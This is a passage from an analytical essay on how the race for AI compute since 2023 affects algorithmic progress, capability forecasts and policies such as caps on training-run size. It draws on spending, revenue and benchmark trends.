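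Companies didn't increase their spending in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Yet the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year and then 2.5× a year from 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Companies most likely moved money from other projects to AI chips first and only later increased their budgets. Nvidia's new H100 also gave them more computing power per chip.

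Training compute shows no such break. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1× a year between 2010 and May 2024, and 4.4× a year from February 2022. The second figure has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5× to 11.8×, so a large change in growth could have gone undetected. Among the ten largest models at any time, growth slowed to about 4.2× a year after 2018. For leading language models, it has been about 5× a year since 2020.

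The two trends are compatible if the race for compute sustained the existing growth in training compute instead of speeding it up. If spending on chips grows 28% a year and their performance per dollar grows about 1.5× a year, that spending buys 13 times as much compute after four years, while training runs that grow 4.1× a year become about 280 times larger. Developers can close that gap for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips or by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020 and will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The boom in chip purchases delayed the point when supply would have limited training runs, though that point may not have been close, because most AI compute is still outside the leading developers, according to Epoch AI.

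Some of the new compute may not have gone into larger training runs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and growth of 4.1× a year from March 2023 would bring that to 2.8 × 10^27 by September 2026. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, far below that trend. If other leading companies are similar, the compute added in the race since 2023 has mainly gone to experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users.

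### Customers, investors and rivals

Executives usually say they are buying compute because customers want it. In *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, a report on 2025 budgets, Amazon's finance chief attributes a 35% increase in capital spending to demand for AI services and infrastructure. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed the idea that cheaper models such as DeepSeek's would reduce overall spending. Companies have an obvious reason to tell investors this, but prices support it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the cost of renting compute, which had historically fallen about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens from AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

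Revenue has also risen quickly at the companies that develop leading models. Todd puts their combined growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and an annualised 8× in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and compute cost about 55% of that, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). For 2025, by contrast, Epoch AI cites "optimistic" company projections of a $5.2 billion loss, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors were paying for much of the compute that year, expecting future sales.

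Cloud companies' capital spending has grown much faster than their revenue. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) reports a 72% rise in hyperscalers' capital spending in a year, while their total revenue had been growing at an average of 10%. At Amazon's cloud division, capital spending fell as a share of revenue from 2015 to 2023 and then climbed above 75%, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Current sales alone can't explain these increases, but the figures don't prove that rivalry was responsible, because a company that expected demand to keep growing would also build ahead of revenue.

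Meta's spending is harder to explain by customer demand, because it has no cloud business comparable to Amazon's or Google's. It planned to raise capital spending from $39.2 billion in 2024 to as much as $65 billion in 2025. Investors evidently distinguished spending to serve paying customers from spending to keep up with competitors. When the four largest spenders reported results in April 2026, Meta's shares fell sharply over its AI spending plans, while Alphabet's and Amazon's rose on strong cloud sales (Fortune, 2026).

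The most direct evidence of rivalry comes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and he puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower figure but also describes the company's success as dependent on access to compute. Risk warnings in a share prospectus are partly a legal precaution, but fear of falling behind is a stated reason for the research programme that uses most of Anthropic's compute.

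How companies use their compute helps to distinguish their motives for acquiring it. A company that wanted only to serve existing demand would use most of its compute to run models for users, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have both spent more on research and development. A monopolist would also do research, but could do it more slowly. The hyperscalers have a different balance because they rent much of their capacity to other businesses. Probably only a minority of the $777 billion in Vanguard's total pays for research on frontier models.

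Governments have a similar motive. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which allows more AI researchers and more simultaneous experiments. On this view, a state that wants to lead in AI should buy chips even if its companies lack customers for them. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

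The evidence makes it likely that rivalry, in addition to real demand, increased spending from 2024 onwards. How much rivalry added is unknown, so the calculations below compare two growth rates for compute without assuming that competition accounts for the whole difference.

### How much progress the extra compute adds

Suppose training compute and experiment compute would each grow 2× a year without a race and 4.1× with one. The slower rate is close to what the hyperscalers' spending before 2023 would have bought. The table shows the yearly contribution to measured algorithmic progress:

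| Source of progress | Exponent | Compute grows 2× a year | Compute grows 4.1× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect: transformer measured against an LSTM | 0.33 | 1.26× | 1.59× |
| Direct effect: mixture-of-experts measured against a dense transformer | 0.10 | 1.07× | 1.15× |
| Direct effect: current transformer measured against itself | 0 | none | none |
| Research effect: experiment compute's contribution | 0.45 | 1.37× | 1.89× |

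Each entry is the growth in compute raised to the exponent. The first row matches the earlier case of a developer who adopts the transformer and then invents nothing. The last row uses an exponent of 0.45 from Greenblatt's model of research and assumes that ideas get harder to find at the rate implied by Cunningham and colleagues' estimates. It leaves out any contribution from researchers or AI labour.

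In this example, the race multiplies yearly progress by 1.38 through research and, if the reference algorithm is an LSTM, by 1.27 through the direct effect. The research effect matters more to anyone building models today because it is the only one that gives developers new methods.

A one-time increase in compute does less for algorithmic progress than steady growth. If a company doubles its experiment compute once, research initially goes 1.37 times as fast. The company then uses up the easier ideas sooner, so its speed gradually returns towards the old rate. Under the same assumptions, its algorithms end up 1.37 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and half of that improvement arrives in about eight months. At the usual rate of 3× a year, the full gain equals only three or four months of progress. To keep speeding up research, a company has to keep raising the growth rate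 of its compute, which is much harder than making one large purchase.

The extra compute also has to reach researchers. Suppose a company doubles its total compute, but the share for research falls from two-thirds to a half because it has more customers to serve. Research compute then rises 1.5-fold and research speeds up by 20%, compared with 37% if the share had stayed the same. If all the new chips served users, neither effect would occur until the added revenue paid for more research.

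The same exponent gives a rough estimate that a country with nine times another's experiment compute would do research about 2.7 times as fast (9^0.45), if the two had equal labour and each pooled its chips. American companies compete with one another and keep many results secret, so America's real advantage from compute is probably smaller.

### Two errors in forecasts

Forecasters who treat compute and algorithms as independent make one mistake when compute slows and another when it speeds up.

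When compute slows, they keep algorithmic progress at its old rate. Take a forecast with compute growing 4.1× a year and algorithms improving 3× a year, so that effective compute grows about 12× a year. If growth in compute falls to 2×, the forecaster multiplies 2 by 3 and predicts 6× a year. But the 3× partly depended on the faster growth in compute:

| What the forecaster allows for | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years |
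|---|---|---|---|
| No link to compute | 3.0× | 6.0× | 216× |
| Research effect only | 2.2× | 4.3× | 82× |
| Research effect, and scale dependence like mixture-of-experts | 2.0× | 4.0× | 66× |
| Research effect, and scale dependence like the transformer against an LSTM | 1.7× | 3.4× | 40× |

The right row depends on how the 3× was estimated. If it came from a long trend that began with LSTMs, the last row applies. If a company measured it by running old and new algorithms on the same budget, the second row is closer, because that comparison already excludes most of the direct effect. Even then, ignoring the link overstates three years of progress by a factor of 2.6. These figures describe the pace after research has adjusted to the slowdown, so the error would be smaller in the first year.

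The other mistake is to count the effect of the race twice. Suppose a forecaster observes algorithms improving at 3× a year during a race, then multiplies this by 1.38 because competition will speed up research. The 3× already includes that effect. The forecast becomes 17× a year instead of 12×, and after three years it is again too high by a factor of 2.6. The extra factor would be justified only if the forecaster expected the race to become more intense than it was in the period the data cover.

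Assuming that compute growth and algorithmic progress are independent also makes forecasts look too certain. If fast compute growth and fast algorithmic progress each have a 50% chance and are independent, there is a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither. If they always occur together, each of those chances is 50%. Real forecasts lie between these cases, but any positive link makes very fast and very slow progress more likely than they would be under independence.

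### A model in which slower compute slows everything

Whitfill and colleagues included the link between compute and progress in a forecast of time horizons. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a person, and an AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

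Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments alone. If ideas get harder to find, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth in experiment compute. With growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale, this gives

growth in time horizon = γ · (growth in training compute + (λ/β) · growth in experiment compute)

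Here γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how strongly research responds to experiment compute, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

The team estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. In their model, if compute growth fell from 4× to 2× a year, algorithmic progress would fall to √3.5, or about 1.9×. It would fall only to 2.6× if labour, given Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, had been growing as fast as compute and kept its earlier growth rate when compute slowed. The team notes that hiring may well slow along with compute, in which case the 1.9× result holds.

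One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate would come seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

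One test of the model used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each with models of several sizes trained by nearly the same method. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after adjusting for how well each model divided its compute between model size and training text. The points levelled off slightly at the top, and two families are a small sample. The team notes that other theoretical models could produce the same pattern.

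That test concerns training compute, so it provides no evidence about the research effect. The central assumption, that labour doesn't limit research, rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. It is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI labour accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, unless Tadepalli is right that much of that acceleration came through additional experiments.

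The model leaves out the direct effect, but adding it would barely change the forecast. A gain that rises as C^0.33 also grows in proportion to compute on a logarithmic scale. The team estimated the overall relationship between compute and capabilities from past data, which already include any such gain. Their forecast therefore requires only that this relationship stay stable, whichever effect produces it.

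The model's projected dates already look too late. Todd estimated from other benchmark scores that Anthropic's Mythos, announced in early 2026, had a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take two more doublings, or 14 months at the old rate. But the projected slowdown hasn't begun, so this early progress can't show whether the delays would be as long as the model predicts.

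### When capabilities accelerated

If the race sped up progress, capabilities should have improved faster some time after 2022. Epoch AI finds that they did. The best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster around April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% around that October.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures by fitting several kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. The best description used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

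The timing is compatible with a race, since chip sales surged in 2023 and companies need months to install chips and use them for experiments. But the direct effect can't easily account for a faster rate of progress. A gain of C^0.33 grows at a constant rate when training compute does, and Epoch AI found no clear increase in the growth of training compute. To explain the change, the direct effect would have to come from a part of training that was growing unusually fast. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, because companies had used little compute on it before.

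The research effect is more plausible. Developers may have needed capable models and plenty of spare compute before they could make reinforcement learning work on reasoning. But researchers could also have come up with a good idea in 2024 for unrelated reasons, and a single acceleration isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, which counts slightly against a general boost from compute. Companies had concentrated reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. Progress sped up on those tasks but not on WeirdML, which suggests that the new training method mattered more than compute in general. The evidence is weak because the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

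### Influence in the other direction

Some of the correlation between compute and algorithms exists because better algorithms attract spending. With ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI found a way to make a language model useful to ordinary people, and investment followed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes an ongoing version of this, in which efficiency lowers the cost of each use but use grows even faster, so total spending keeps rising.

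Scale-dependent algorithms give companies a further reason to spend. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, ten times as much compute lowers an LSTM's reducible loss by 14% and a modern transformer's by 19%. Discovering a method that gains more from compute makes a large budget more valuable, which encourages competitors to outbid one another for chips. A forecaster who attributes the whole correlation between compute and progress to compute would therefore overestimate how much progress a spending cut would prevent.

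Competition can also slow algorithmic progress by encouraging secrecy. If five companies of equal size keep their methods to themselves and all test the same ideas, the industry funds five research programmes but makes only one programme's worth of discoveries. In practice, duplication is not complete, because staff change jobs and companies learn from one another's products. In mid-2026, the best models with downloadable weights were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to *The Epoch Brief*. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, but it was still short enough to suggest that useful methods spread or get rediscovered quickly.

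A shortage of compute can have the opposite effect to a race, because it rewards efficiency. DeepSeek's work with restricted chips is the usual example, and Anthropic may be another. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, and Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. But Anthropic's compute spending has also been growing faster, at 4× a year compared with 3× at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of compute determines the pace of algorithmic progress, so a smaller company whose compute grows faster should improve its algorithms faster.

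### What limits on compute would do

If much of algorithmic progress depends on compute, limits on compute should slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth. Gundlach and colleagues expect energy shortages, chip supply or regulation to have this effect, and add that limits would make new scale-dependent methods both harder to discover and less useful. Tillman works out what this means for policy in Forethought's August 2026 notes on the subject.

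Tillman puts the gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400× at the budgets developers actually used, and at 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Both totals rest on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. The current version gives 3,360× by 2023, and its fitted curves imply about 160× at 10^18 FLOP. From 2012 to 2023, these gains average 2.1× and 1.6× a year. Holding compute fixed therefore removes a little over a third of the progress on a logarithmic scale, compared with half in Tillman's figures.

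Tillman first considers a cap on the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Its supporters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so after five years a run at the cap could match one that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. To prevent this, the proposal would also ban some algorithmic research. If the compute needed fell 1.6-fold a year instead, the equivalent after five years would be only about 10^25 FLOP. Tillman concludes that a cap would work better than its supporters assumed, which weakens the case for restricting research.

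That conclusion depends on the rate of progress for runs at the cap, which a historical average can't give. The fixed-budget gain comes almost entirely from the transformer, which developers already have. Without the transformer, Gundlach and colleagues' constant gains amount to 2.6× in 11 years, not counting gains from better data. But MIRI found that the compute needed to match an existing model has recently fallen by a median of 16× a year. This catch-up rate is closer to what a regulator would face, and it would undermine a cap very quickly. The rate would probably fall under a cap, because developers have often trained smaller models using larger ones that the cap would forbid. But developers could still use existing large models this way, so any agreement would also have to cover those models.

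A cap on single runs would also leave most experiments unaffected. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If a cap freed that whole tenth for experiments, and experiments already used the rest, experiment compute would rise by 11% and research would speed up by about 5%. The cap would stop larger runs from making known methods more valuable, but compute would still contribute to new discoveries through experiments. A limit on total compute would restrict both effects, but it would also restrict the compute that serves users. It would have to be fairly tight to stop discoveries altogether, given Barnett's finding that a limit as low as GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of past innovations.

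Tillman's other case is the reverse, a policy that lets training runs grow while holding back research on algorithms. A plan called *AI 2040* would do this, raising the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. He expects the attempt to slow algorithmic progress to fail because larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. Researchers could easily mistake a method's 1.1× gain at 10^26 FLOP for noise. At 10^32 FLOP, the same method would be worth 4.4× if its gain grows like that of mixture-of-experts, or about 100× if it grows like the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

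Larger runs might also make new kinds of method useful, as they did for reinforcement learning on reasoning. Tillman therefore thinks past rates are a poor guide to what researchers would find at 10^32 FLOP, and that progress there could be slower or faster than today. The argument is weaker for methods with constant gains, such as most of the transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Larger runs wouldn't make those easier to recognise, so restrictions on research would work about as well at 10^32 FLOP as they do now.
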